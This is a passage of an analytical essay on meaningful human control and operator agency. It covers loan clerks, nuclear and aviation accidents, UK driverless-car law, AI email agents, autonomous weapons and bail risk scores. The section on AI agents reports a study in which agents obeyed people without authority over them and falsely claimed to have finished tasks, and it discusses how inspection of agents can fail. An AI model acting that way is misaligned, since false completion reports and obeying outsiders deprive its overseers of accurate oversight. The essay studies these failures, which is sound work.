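The two standards would coincide if one person did everything, as when a lender works alone, sets her own lawful policy, understands her program and decides each application on its merits. Her control requires agency, because her decisions can track the facts only if she has the time, information and authority to consider them. If she uses that agency, she also has control, because her decisions respond to her reasons, and she satisfies tracing by understanding the program and knowing that nobody else can answer for it.

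If any part of this assumption fails, the system may meet one standard but not the other. If she lets the program decide overnight, she may keep control without deciding the cases. If she works for a bank that sets the goals, she may have the authority to decide each case but use it to pursue aims the bank rejects. If she doesn't understand the program, she may still judge individual files well, but perhaps nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Large organisations divide these tasks between people, so they need to consider the two standards separately.

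### Three views of how agency and control are related

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat agency as part of control. They divide human agency into the power to set a system's goals and the final authority over crucial choices, and cite Wagner on how to distribute that authority. An AI may decide low-risk matters, such as data entry, by itself. For moderate risks, such as content moderation, it may propose decisions under human supervision. For high risks, such as surgery or autonomous weapons, a human must make the final decision. If a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic program, the doctor's correction must take effect.

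For high-risk decisions, then, Liu and Xu require an operator who can decide. They also adopt tracking and tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe these two conditions as necessary, which in principle leaves room for a third, but they deny that someone must always decide close to the moment of action. A highly autonomous weapon could therefore be under control on their theory but not on Liu and Xu's.

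*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2025 workshop in Germany, where researchers concluded that human oversight is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human agency. They use "oversight" to mean roughly the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for meaningful human control, and "agency" to mean the capacity of teachers and pupils to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence events.

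Oversight isn't sufficient for agency, because a school could supervise an AI tutor closely while its pupils copy the answers without thinking. Viberg and colleagues add that people need skill and motivation, and that too much monitoring can reduce their agency.

The claim that oversight is necessary is less well supported. Viberg and colleagues say that automating some tasks without human oversight could increase agency. For example, if a program writes the feedback on homework, a teacher could spend the time saved helping pupils use it. Both claims can be true if the school needs oversight of its arrangements as a whole but not of every task. The workshop's conclusion is a considered opinion rather than an experimental result, and it partly follows from defining agency to include meaningful control.

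Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) take a third view in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers from leading human-computer interaction conferences about people and AI making creative work together. They associate agency with intentionally starting an action and feeling that one is directing it towards a goal. Control is the means of carrying out the action, such as commands and settings. Somebody who decides to write a sad song exercises agency, and uses controls to change its tempo and key.

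Zhang and colleagues' terms would almost swap the usual labels in the bank example. In their terms, the head of lending exercises agency when she decides that the bank should lend to part-time workers, and the clerk has control because his "grant" and "refuse" buttons work. Wagner, however, would count the clerk's authority to use those buttons as part of his agency.

### Which disagreements are about words

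One way to test whether people disagree about more than words is to describe a case in full without using "agency" or "control". If they then agree about what is wrong with the case and what should change, they disagreed only about the words.

Zhang and colleagues put setting goals under agency, while *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts both setting goals and achieving them as part of being "in control". This is mostly a difference in wording, and an assessor has to find out who set the bank's lending policy either way.

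The word "control" can mean what Wagner calls agency. He asks in his title whether people are "liable, but not in control", and in his subtitle calls what they lack meaningful human agency. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), an article about authorship, reports a distinction between *causal* control, the technical ability to intervene, and *normative* control, which requires an informed and justified intervention by a competent authority. A clerk who can click "refuse" has causal control, but to have normative control he would need much of what Wagner requires, including information, competence and authority.

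Whether an operator must be able to change each high-risk decision is a substantive question, so changing the words would not settle it. Liu and Xu could agree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven on every fact about an autonomous weapon and still disagree about whether anyone should use it. The question about education is also substantive, but partly empirical. Researchers could compare schools that check automated feedback with schools that don't, to see whether checking gives teachers and pupils more real choices.

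Bode's view that agency is a dimension of control resembles Liu and Xu's, but she includes the agency of developers and testers. One can therefore use her terms without requiring an operator's decision in every case.

### Blame without power

The standards differ most in what they imply about an operator who takes the blame for something they could hardly influence. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator instead protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

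One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. News reports focused on human error, although the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

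An assessor testing for agency would find the operators' role defective because they could switch off the pumps but lacked the information to use that power well. Better gauges would help, and until the plant had them it would be unfair to hold the operators heavily liable. An assessor testing for control would look for someone else to whom responsibility could be traced, such as a designer, manager or regulator who understood both the plant's weaknesses and their own duty to deal with them.

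Elish argues that anyone who looks only at the operators' agency misses the control that designers, managers and regulators had. But finding a responsible manager doesn't improve the operators' own agency. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a chatbot recommends a drug that would harm the patient and people blame the nurse for not catching the error. Giving the nurse more time and the patient's records would improve her agency, but it wouldn't by itself meet the tracing condition, for which the hospital would need somebody who understands how the chatbot fails and accepts responsibility for using it.

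A moral crumple zone can also hide a responsibility gap. If nobody satisfies tracing, blaming the nurse makes it look as though somebody does. There is no gap if a manager satisfies tracing but everyone blames the nurse, because people are then blaming the wrong person. An assessor therefore can't establish tracing by showing that the hospital disciplined someone.

Suppose the nurse knows exactly how the chatbot fails and expects blame for its errors, but has no authority to depart from its advice. Although both parts of tracing concern what a person understands, she doesn't seem to satisfy both. She must understand that others may *legitimately* blame her, and it is hard to see how they could if she can't do anything about the errors. Somebody must also be able to prevent harm, so both standards require a person with real power, though only agency requires that person to be the operator.

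### When blaming the operator is a mistake

Some rules make it likely that the operator will take the blame. Elish discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

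Liu and Xu's approach to self-driving cars could have a similar effect. They hold the developer liable for a crash caused by a flaw in the algorithm, and the user liable for one caused by the user's failure to take over promptly. By Wagner's standard, this is fair only if the user had enough time to take over. A driver who got four seconds' warning, instead of the ten or so needed for basic control, would be liable for failing to do something almost impossible. Liu and Xu also want systems to match people's cognitive abilities, so they may be assuming an adequate warning, but they don't mention one in their liability rule.

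An operator may also deserve some blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's original safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the driver was negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. She probably had some agency, since she could have watched the road. That doesn't clear the engineers or managers, because tracing requires at least one responsible person and allows several.

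*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* proposes checking whether the operator could practically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough. Moral blame would be unfair unless both were true. Wagner's criteria help to answer both questions. However, an operator who could not have acted differently in the emergency may still be responsible for an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is. Many people seem to reason this way. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars responsible for crashes, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

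But people also blame operators who acted correctly. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) examines control room operators whose alarm system was so much better than their own judgement that the best policy was always to follow it. The study's measure of causal responsibility counts only what the human adds to the outcome, so operators who followed this policy had none. Senior managers still considered them much more responsible. The study's result depends on its measure, since an operator who adds nothing to the outcome may still have the authority to disobey the alarm. Even so, the managers' view is a problem because it could lead them to punish an operator for rightly trusting the system.

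Operators don't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. A software error made it indicate that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer mistake. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the error only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before they know much about the system. Her article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she thinks they can influence official reports and the law.

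Baum and colleagues propose that whoever sets an AI agent's instructions should be *answerable* for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The head of the research group would owe a colleague an explanation if her agent revealed his unpublished results, however careful her instructions had been. Wagner's worry about liability without power wouldn't apply to her in the same way, since she chose to use the agent and could limit what it did. It would apply to an assistant who had to approve a message from the agent every few seconds.

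## Systems under control whose operators have no agency

The loan system whose clerk could only press "confirm" was easy to judge, because one fact decided each loan and the head of lending understood the whole program. Aircraft, cars, AI agents and weapons are harder to judge. Their operators may have no say over individual cases, and some of these systems have no operator. Whether they are under meaningful human control depends on how they work, where people use them and who understands them.

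### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The collision avoidance systems on two airliners coordinate with each other, and a pilot with two seconds to react can't work out whether to override hers. She therefore lacks meaningful agency in the emergency, however skilled she is.

Tracking looks more promising, because everybody involved has the same reason to act, to keep the planes apart. An assessor could use a simulator to vary the relevant facts, such as the planes' heights and speeds. The most revealing test is probably to have a pilot disobey her system. Suppose the systems plan for plane A to climb and plane B to descend, but B's pilot climbs too. If A's system carries on with the plan, it may cause a collision.

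A's pilot is allowed to override her system when B's pilot is obviously overriding his. But if she is the only part of the arrangement that could respond to B's climb, and she has no time to do so, the arrangement fails tracking *because* she lacks agency. If A's system detects the climb and changes course by itself, her lack of agency doesn't matter for tracking.

The system also has to respond to the planes' real positions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that many crashes have resulted from wrong sensor data. If a sensor reports the wrong height, a system that steers correctly for that reading does not track the plane's real height.

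Responsibility for a collision may trace back to the pilot's earlier checks or to the people she relied on, but finding someone who made a mistake doesn't show that anyone meets the tracing condition. A mechanic who fits a faulty sensor is at fault but may know little about how the whole system behaves. A chief engineer is more likely to meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use collision avoidance to explain their theory and don't test a real system, so their example doesn't show that any particular airliner passes.

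### Cars without a driver

A driverless car has no operator whose agency an assessor could test, unless somebody supervises it remotely. Calvert includes such a supervisor in his framework, partly as a backup if control by the car and its user fails. A supervisor who gets a call from a stationary car and has a minute to look at the road may have agency over what the car does next, but she has none over an emergency stop that ends before she sees it.

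The car can still be under meaningful human control, and giving it a separate lane can help. Suppose it fails to brake for one in every 100 cyclists who get in its way. On an ordinary road where cyclists get in its way 1,000 times a year, it fails about ten times a year. In a separate lane where this happens once a year, it fails about once a century. The car is no better at recognising cyclists, but the car and lane together respond much more reliably to the reason for protecting them. The assessor has to inspect the barriers and junctions as well as the car, because the verdict depends on how often cyclists get into the lane.

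The self-driving test in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is similarly specific to location and circumstance. The government judges whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the locations and circumstances intended for it, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets. According to 39 Essex's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the authorisation must state these locations and circumstances, which gives an assessor a written starting point for testing whether the car tracks the facts there.

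Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. An authorised car can therefore drive itself without an operator's agency.

The Act changes who is responsible accordingly. A *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while the self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The protection covers things like signalling, but not the person's own condition or qualifications. It can continue after they take back control, unless the offence also results from their driving worse than a careful and competent driver would.

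Responsibility for how the car drives passes to a company, the *authorised self-driving entity*. Vehicles that can make a whole journey with no user-in-charge also need a licensed operator to oversee them, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. This shift in responsibility largely answers Wagner's worry about liability without power, since the person in the seat no longer takes the blame for driving they didn't do.

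The public register doesn't establish tracing, which requires a human with both kinds of understanding. A company's engineers might assume that the licensed operator checks for closed roads, while the operator's staff assume that the software recognises them. The register would still name a responsible company, even if nobody there understood the problem.

Much of this scheme was not yet in operation in November 2026. According to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, the government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, and a pilot scheme already allows cars with no human driver. The pilot requires a permit for passenger services, and the government put the regulations for those permits before Parliament in April 2026.

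London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve opened in September 2026, didn't use that route. Its cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*), so the service is not yet an example of control without an operator. Another company hopes to start fully driverless rides in 2027, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. London's transport authority can agree to or refuse such services, but it can't manage them. The mayor wants powers to limit congestion and the number of cars. Without those powers, the system may respond to the national government's reasons better than to the city's.

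The government's safety standard is also still a draft. The government consulted until September 2026 on ten principles, listed in Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, such as detecting hazards early and adapting to the weather. The cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament must still approve the final version, and the draft describes behaviour without setting numerical targets. It therefore gives assessors no maximum failure rate for tracking.

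An American case shows why a good average record isn't enough. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from running its driverless cars on motorways after several incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars in June because a software problem could lead them into closed construction zones. Waymo's claim of a very low rate of crashes with serious injuries may be true, but a car that drives past a closure sign has failed to respond to an important fact. Keeping the cars off motorways works like a separate lane, because they no longer meet those closures.

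### AI agents that take many small steps

The head of the research group has no agency over her email agent's routine replies, but she may have agency over the few messages it refers to her, if she has time to read them properly.

Baum and colleagues call the instructions she writes beforehand a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content:

- *Purposes*: what the agent should achieve, such as keeping her correspondence up to date.
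- *Authorisation boundaries*: what it may and may not do, such as declining meetings but never sending out unpublished work.
- *Considerations*: the values and commitments that should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to supervise students.
- *Escalation triggers*: the conditions under which it must refer a matter to her, such as a complaint or serious uncertainty.

A human secretary would need less of this in writing. He would learn what matters to the group by working there, and she could ask him whether he understood why a rule mattered. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an AI agent to learn this way, so she has to make her distal reasons explicit.

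Someone who approves messages one at a time could also miss the most important errors. In one of their examples, the agent declines meetings for reasons that each look sensible, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. She would object to the pattern, although she might have approved each refusal.

She therefore inspects the agent's work afterwards and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways this arrangement can fail, which could look like this in her case:

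| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes down that supervising students is a priority | The head of the group |
| Translation | She writes it down, but the software can't put it into a form the agent can use, or her revision never reaches the agent | The software provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction in a usable form and still doesn't follow it | The software provider |
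| Inspection | The logs show the pattern, but she doesn't look for it | The head of the group, or the provider if the logs are unreadable |

An assessor can find out which failure occurred by comparing what she wrote, what the agent received, what it did and what she read afterwards. More than one person may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for the provider means less for her.

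Errors are hard to find by inspection. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 items a week (50 an hour for 40 hours) and wrongly forwards an unpublished manuscript ten times. If she reads 50 items chosen at random, there is about a 78% chance she finds none of the ten errors. She would do better to look at every message with an attachment, and to count refusals separately for students, journalists and colleagues. Both methods require her to know roughly what kind of error to look for.

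She also can't rely on the agent's own account of its work. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others, who found eleven kinds of failure in working agents. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. If her logs contain only such reports, she won't find the failure however carefully she inspects them.

So the agent is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour changes when her agenda or the relevant facts change, and she or somebody else understands how it fails and accepts responsibility for using it. Baum and colleagues describe what this would require and leave open whether current technology can meet these requirements. They conclude that if it can't, people should postpone high-risk uses of agents rather than lower the standard.

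### Weapons that select targets without a human in the loop

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted in 2018 that autonomous weapons could pass their test on an ordinary battlefield. A weapon would have to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and also from civilians who seem to have joined the fighting. They thought future weapons might pass if people used them only for suitable operations. They agreed with Mark Roorda that nobody needs to control a weapon at the moment of attack. But they disagreed with his view that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon.

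Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, makes a stronger case that weapons can be under control even when nobody can guide or stop them after launch. Their operators have no agency over the choice of a particular target, but Wood argues that commanders can exercise meaningful control by deciding beforehand where, when and against what the weapon may be used. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *firing loop*, in which the weapon applies its rules, and the *policy loop*, in which people set them, and holds that the policy loop is the one that matters.

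He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. They can also add a camera, require several sensors to agree before it fires, or load a list of markings it must never attack.

Suppose 20 tanks and five tractors cross an area during the day, and the weapon attacks every heavy vehicle it detects. One target in five will be a tractor. If 20 tanks cross each night and a tractor crosses only once in ten nights, about one target in 200 will be a tractor. Choosing to attack at night makes the attack far more discriminating, even though the weapon is the same.

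On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, the verdict then depends on whether one in 200 is reliable enough for this purpose, whether the commander has good evidence for the figure, and whether she understands the weapon and her responsibility. The verdict could change overnight if farmers began working late to bring in the harvest.

Wood would count the weapon as under control even when it hits a tractor, as long as the commander knew of this risk and took precautions. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians may be inside. The soldier controls the grenade, but not everything that happens when it explodes.

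Wood's version of meaningful human control is different because he rejects tracking as a requirement. His example is a smart thermostat that keeps his office comfortable for him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat doesn't respond to his moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood thinks he still controls it but has forgotten his duty to his colleague.

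A defender of tracking could accept part of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond only to the reasons relevant to its use, and the defender might say that a thermostat need only respond to its owner's wish for comfort. But Wood also says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun, though not of where the bullets land. The two versions clearly differ in this case. Control of the gun may be enough to blame the shooter, but people standing nearby need the bullets' effects to depend on whether they are there.

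Wood requires users to know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. He also assumes that armed forces are trying to obey the law, and he doesn't claim that a weapon is acceptable just because it is under control.

Wood's main distinction is between *will-extending* and *will-offloading* systems. A will-extending system carries out something its user has already decided to do, such as destroying the tanks in a particular area. With a will-offloading system, people let the machine's recommendation replace their own judgement. His chief example is software that suggests targets to military staff. If an analyst approves whatever it suggests, he thinks she has no meaningful control, even though a human makes every final decision.

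One could object that a senior officer also sets the rules for target-suggesting software, just as a commander does for a weapon. Wood replies that the commander has to think through the whole attack before launch, whereas the analyst starts from the machine's suggestion, which affects how she thinks about everything else. This difference holds in many cases, but a commander who accepts the manufacturer's default settings without thinking has also offloaded her judgement, and Wood allows that good design and training can help an analyst judge better. The distinction therefore depends on how people use a system, and an assessor should ask how the commander chose the settings.

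### Whether this is control in name only

Nobody decided to refuse a particular student or attack a particular tractor. A critic could therefore say that the research head and the commander have control in name only, because all they did was fill in some settings earlier.

Wood answers that people already accept control of this kind. Nobody can recall a long-range artillery shell after firing it, and some defensive systems have to shoot down missiles faster than a human could approve each shot. If control required a human decision at the moment of every attack, these weapons would not be under control either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks control always requires such a decision. It is weaker against someone who accepts the shell because its user chose where it would land, but objects to a weapon that will choose among vehicles nobody has seen yet.

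Baum and colleagues take seriously the worry that control could be an illusion. A company could write an excellent agenda, hold regular inspections and keep perfect records without changing how the agent behaves. They argue that three features of their approach make this easier to detect: the agenda has to give reasons and not just rules, the inspector has to look at patterns across many actions, and the person in charge must answer for harm even if she completed all the paperwork. They admit that none of these features prevents the illusion.

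The last feature is the least helpful here, because making somebody answer for an agent's behaviour gives her a motive to control it, but she may still be unable to. A better check is to change the agenda and see whether the agent's decisions change. If the research head gives students priority and the agent goes on refusing them at the same rate, her control is nominal. If the refusals fall, and rise again when she withdraws the instruction in a test copy, she has at least some real control, although she didn't decide any of the cases.

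Another objection concerns *moral luck*, which is luck that affects how we judge people morally. Suppose two research heads write the same sensible agenda for their agents. One head's agent gets a strange request that neither head foresaw and reveals a colleague's results, while the other's agent never gets such a request. It seems unfair to judge the first head more harshly than the second. And if the outcome was luck, it is hard to see how either head was in control.

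Baum and colleagues reply by separating answerability from blame. The first head still owes her colleague an explanation, but she isn't to blame if she can justify what she did or show that she couldn't reasonably have known about the gap in her instructions. Bad luck therefore doesn't make a reasonable agenda negligent.

This answers the question of blame fairly convincingly, but it doesn't show that she controlled the strange case, because a person can owe an explanation for something she had no control over. So she controls how the agent handles the kinds of case it reliably responds to, but not how it handles the rest.

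"Control in name only" is therefore too strong as a general description of these systems, though it fits an arrangement whose only evidence of control is its paperwork. The objection also has a moral version that no test of tracking could answer. Someone who agrees with Asaro that a human must judge each use of lethal force can accept that the commander's settings work perfectly and still think she owed the people in the tank a decision that she failed to make.

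### What is lost when no one can respond to the individual case

Rules written in advance may go wrong in cases their author didn't foresee. The research head might tell her agent to decline unexpected requests from the media. If an old collaborator who now also works as a journalist then writes to her, she would want to reply, but the agent may treat the message as only a media request. An exception for collaborators would solve this case but not others. Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a fact that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another, so no list of rules could cover every case.

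Escalation triggers help only if the agent detects that a case is unusual. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and others in which language models handled neatly written ethical problems well but struggled to pick out the morally important facts from a lot of irrelevant detail. The agent may therefore fail to escalate the cases that most need a person, because it doesn't detect that they are unusual.

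An operator with agency could also stop a mistake the first time it happened. Without one, the agent may repeat the mistake until the next inspection. How much this matters depends on how well the operator would have decided. A pilot with two seconds to decide might well do worse than the collision avoidance system, so giving her the decision could make flying more dangerous. A lending officer with an hour and a complete file might notice that the program has confused two people with the same name.

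The affected person also loses the chance to persuade someone before the decision takes effect. A student can't tell the head of the group that her problem is urgent if the agent has already refused the meeting. Baum and colleagues hold that she is still entitled to an explanation, even if the head can't reconstruct why the agent refused her. They add that people can use this right only if they have the resources to complain and institutions recognise the right. A student who sees the head in the corridor can probably complain, but a stranger whose private information passed through the agent may not know that the agent exists.

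Correcting the rules afterwards is more useful when someone can also repair the harm. The research head can apologise to the student and meet her the next day. A commander who learns that her weapon hit a tractor can keep the weapon away from farms in future, but she can't repair the harm to the farmer.

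## Systems whose operators have agency but which escape control

An operator with agency might have noticed that the research head's agent was turning away a student with an urgent problem, but a system can be out of control even when its operators have agency. The clerk who tossed a coin was an extreme example, because he never used his agency. Even careful operators can fail to control a system if they rely on a score that measures the wrong thing or see only the cases a machine passes on to them. Their decisions may also each be sensible but add up to a pattern that nobody wanted.

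### A score that measures the wrong thing

American judges often require defendants to deposit money before they can leave jail to wait for their trial. This is *cash bail*. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which predicts how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released without bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, object that this prediction doesn't tell the judge whether bail would make any difference. They divide defendants into four groups:

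- *Safe*: the police would not rearrest them, with or without bail.
- *Preventable*: the police would rearrest them only if the judge released them without bail.
- *Backlash*: the police would rearrest them only if the judge demanded bail, perhaps because they lost their job while in jail.
- *Hopeless*: the police would rearrest them either way.

Bail prevents crime only among defendants who would offend without it but not with it. A risk score predicts only what happens without bail, so it can't separate these defendants from those who would offend either way.

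Suppose a judge sees two groups of 100 defendants, and every defendant has a 30% risk of rearrest. Demanding bail from everyone would prevent 25 of the 30 expected crimes in one group but only 5 in the other. In each group, it would also burden 70 people who would not have offended anyway. Because the risk score is the same for everyone, it gives her no reason to treat the groups differently, however long she studies it.

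She might do better by finding out why a defendant keeps missing court. If he has no transport, a lift would help more than bail. But the score may draw her attention away from such questions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. The experiments suggest that seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. The legislature and the judges may both want bail to be used where it prevents crime, while the courts respond to something else.

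Imai and colleagues have not built a better score for any court. Building one would require estimating what each defendant would do under a decision the judge didn't make, which nobody can observe directly.

### A machine that chooses the cases

The bank's clerks, like Facebook's moderators, may see only the cases that a program sends them. Suppose the program receives 10,000 applications, grants 6,000, refuses 3,000 and sends the 1,000 doubtful ones to clerks. The clerks have an hour for each, the complete file and full authority, and they correct all 50 of the program's errors in these cases. But the program has also wrongly refused 200 people whose applications the clerks never see, because it confused each of them with somebody of the same name.

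The clerks have agency over every case they see, and they would do very well on a test that mixed fictional applications into their queue. But the bank's decisions don't track the facts for the 200 people whose files no clerk opened. To find these errors, the bank has to look outside the queue. It could give experienced lenders a random sample of 100 automatic refusals, which would contain about seven of the errors on average and almost certainly at least one.

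The bank can't find the problem in its ordinary records, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay a loan. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in court. If a judge demands bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, since earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. It makes errors hard to find whether a machine or a person made the decision.

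### How Kentucky's judges used their discretion

In June 2011, Kentucky's judges, who already knew defendants' risk levels, also began to receive recommendations. For defendants with a low or moderate risk, the recommendation was to set no money bail. Judges could depart from it and often did.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The share actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

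The Intercept (2020) reports a larger initial effect, from a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016. The two results are compatible because a defendant who would have paid bail before the change leaves jail either way, so releasing him without bail adds to the 13 points but not to the four. Stevenson wrote in her study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, that there was still virtually no evidence on how risk assessment affected imprisonment, crime or racial disparities.

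These results are no longer current, but they show how operators can defeat a policy by exercising their agency. The judges had full authority to depart from the recommendation, and their departures prevented most of the change it could have produced. That isn't necessarily bad, because some judges may have had good reasons that the score left out. An assessor would want to know those reasons.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared judges' decisions for defendants on either side of a risk-score cutoff, before and after June 2011. Only defendants below the cutoff received the lenient recommendation. The judges had the risk predictions throughout, so any effect had to come from the recommendation itself. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Another abstract of the paper gives 30–40% for cases close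 to the cutoff.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant committed a violent crime after release, the judge could point out that the release followed the official advice. Albright infers this from how judges behaved, not from anything they admitted. If the explanation is right, some decisions depended on who would be blamed for a mistake, which is no reason to keep a particular defendant in jail.

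### How a gap can arise although each judge is consistent

The recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical risk scores. Albright found that this was mainly because judges who handled cases in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

An invented example shows how this works. Two judges each see 100 defendants with the same low risk score. Judge A releases 70% of defendants without bail and Judge B releases 40%, and neither pays any attention to race:

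| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Judge B | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Both judges together | 64 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

White defendants are 18 percentage points more likely to go free, although each judge treats everyone in her own court alike. Judge A could defend her decisions, and perhaps Judge B could too, since she may just be more cautious. Neither can see the gap from her own files. If the legislature wanted people with the same risk to have the same chance of release, the system doesn't track that reason.

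The example leaves out bias within a single court, which Albright's data don't rule out. But it shows that an assessor could examine every judge, find that each has agency and is consistent, and still miss the problem.

### Two randomised trials with opposite results

Researchers have since tested risk scores in randomised trials. Two of these trials tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation.

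Imai and colleagues ran one of the trials in four Utah counties and analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and the trial randomly varied whether the file included the PSA. When the PSA recommended release, judges still demanded cash bail in about 80% of cases if they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 72% if they had (52.7% and 46.1% of all cases in each group). So seeing the recommendation made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still rejected most of the release recommendations they saw.

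It is hard to say whether the judges were right to do so. In the group without the PSA, the police rearrested 9.8% of the defendants whom both the judge and the PSA would release, and 14.0% of those from whom the judge demanded bail although the PSA recommended release. These raw figures could mean that the judges recognised people who were riskier than their scores suggested, or that bail made some defendants more likely to offend.

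Imai and colleagues then calculated whether decisions were better with or without the PSA, and the answer depended on how much harm they assumed bail, crime and unnecessary detention do. If bail is very harmful to defendants, the decisions made with the PSA, which were more lenient, tend to be better. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each of these harms matters before an assessor can say whether the courts respond to them properly.

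In interim data on 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found judicial decisions that were more lenient than the PSA recommended. Decisions made without the PSA differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases, compared with about 25% of decisions made with it. Even with the PSA, most disagreements were still cases in which it recommended bail and the judge didn't demand it.

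Because of the selective labels problem, Ben-Michael and colleagues couldn't measure the judge's error rate. But the judge received the PSA in a randomly selected set of cases, so they could estimate the difference between the error rates with and without it. They found no significant difference. Following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, especially by requiring bail from people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the trial's data are several years old.

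The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each place has its own rules for turning them into recommendations, so the two trials don't show that Utah's judges are harsh by nature and Wisconsin's lenient. Judges may also have good grounds for departing from a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an earlier account of the Dane County trial, explains that the judge must by law consider a defendant's ties to the community, which the PSA doesn't measure. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), one judge said they largely disregarded the scores and looked at the details behind them. Another tended to follow the recommendation unless it differed greatly from their own view.

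### Whether overrides correct errors

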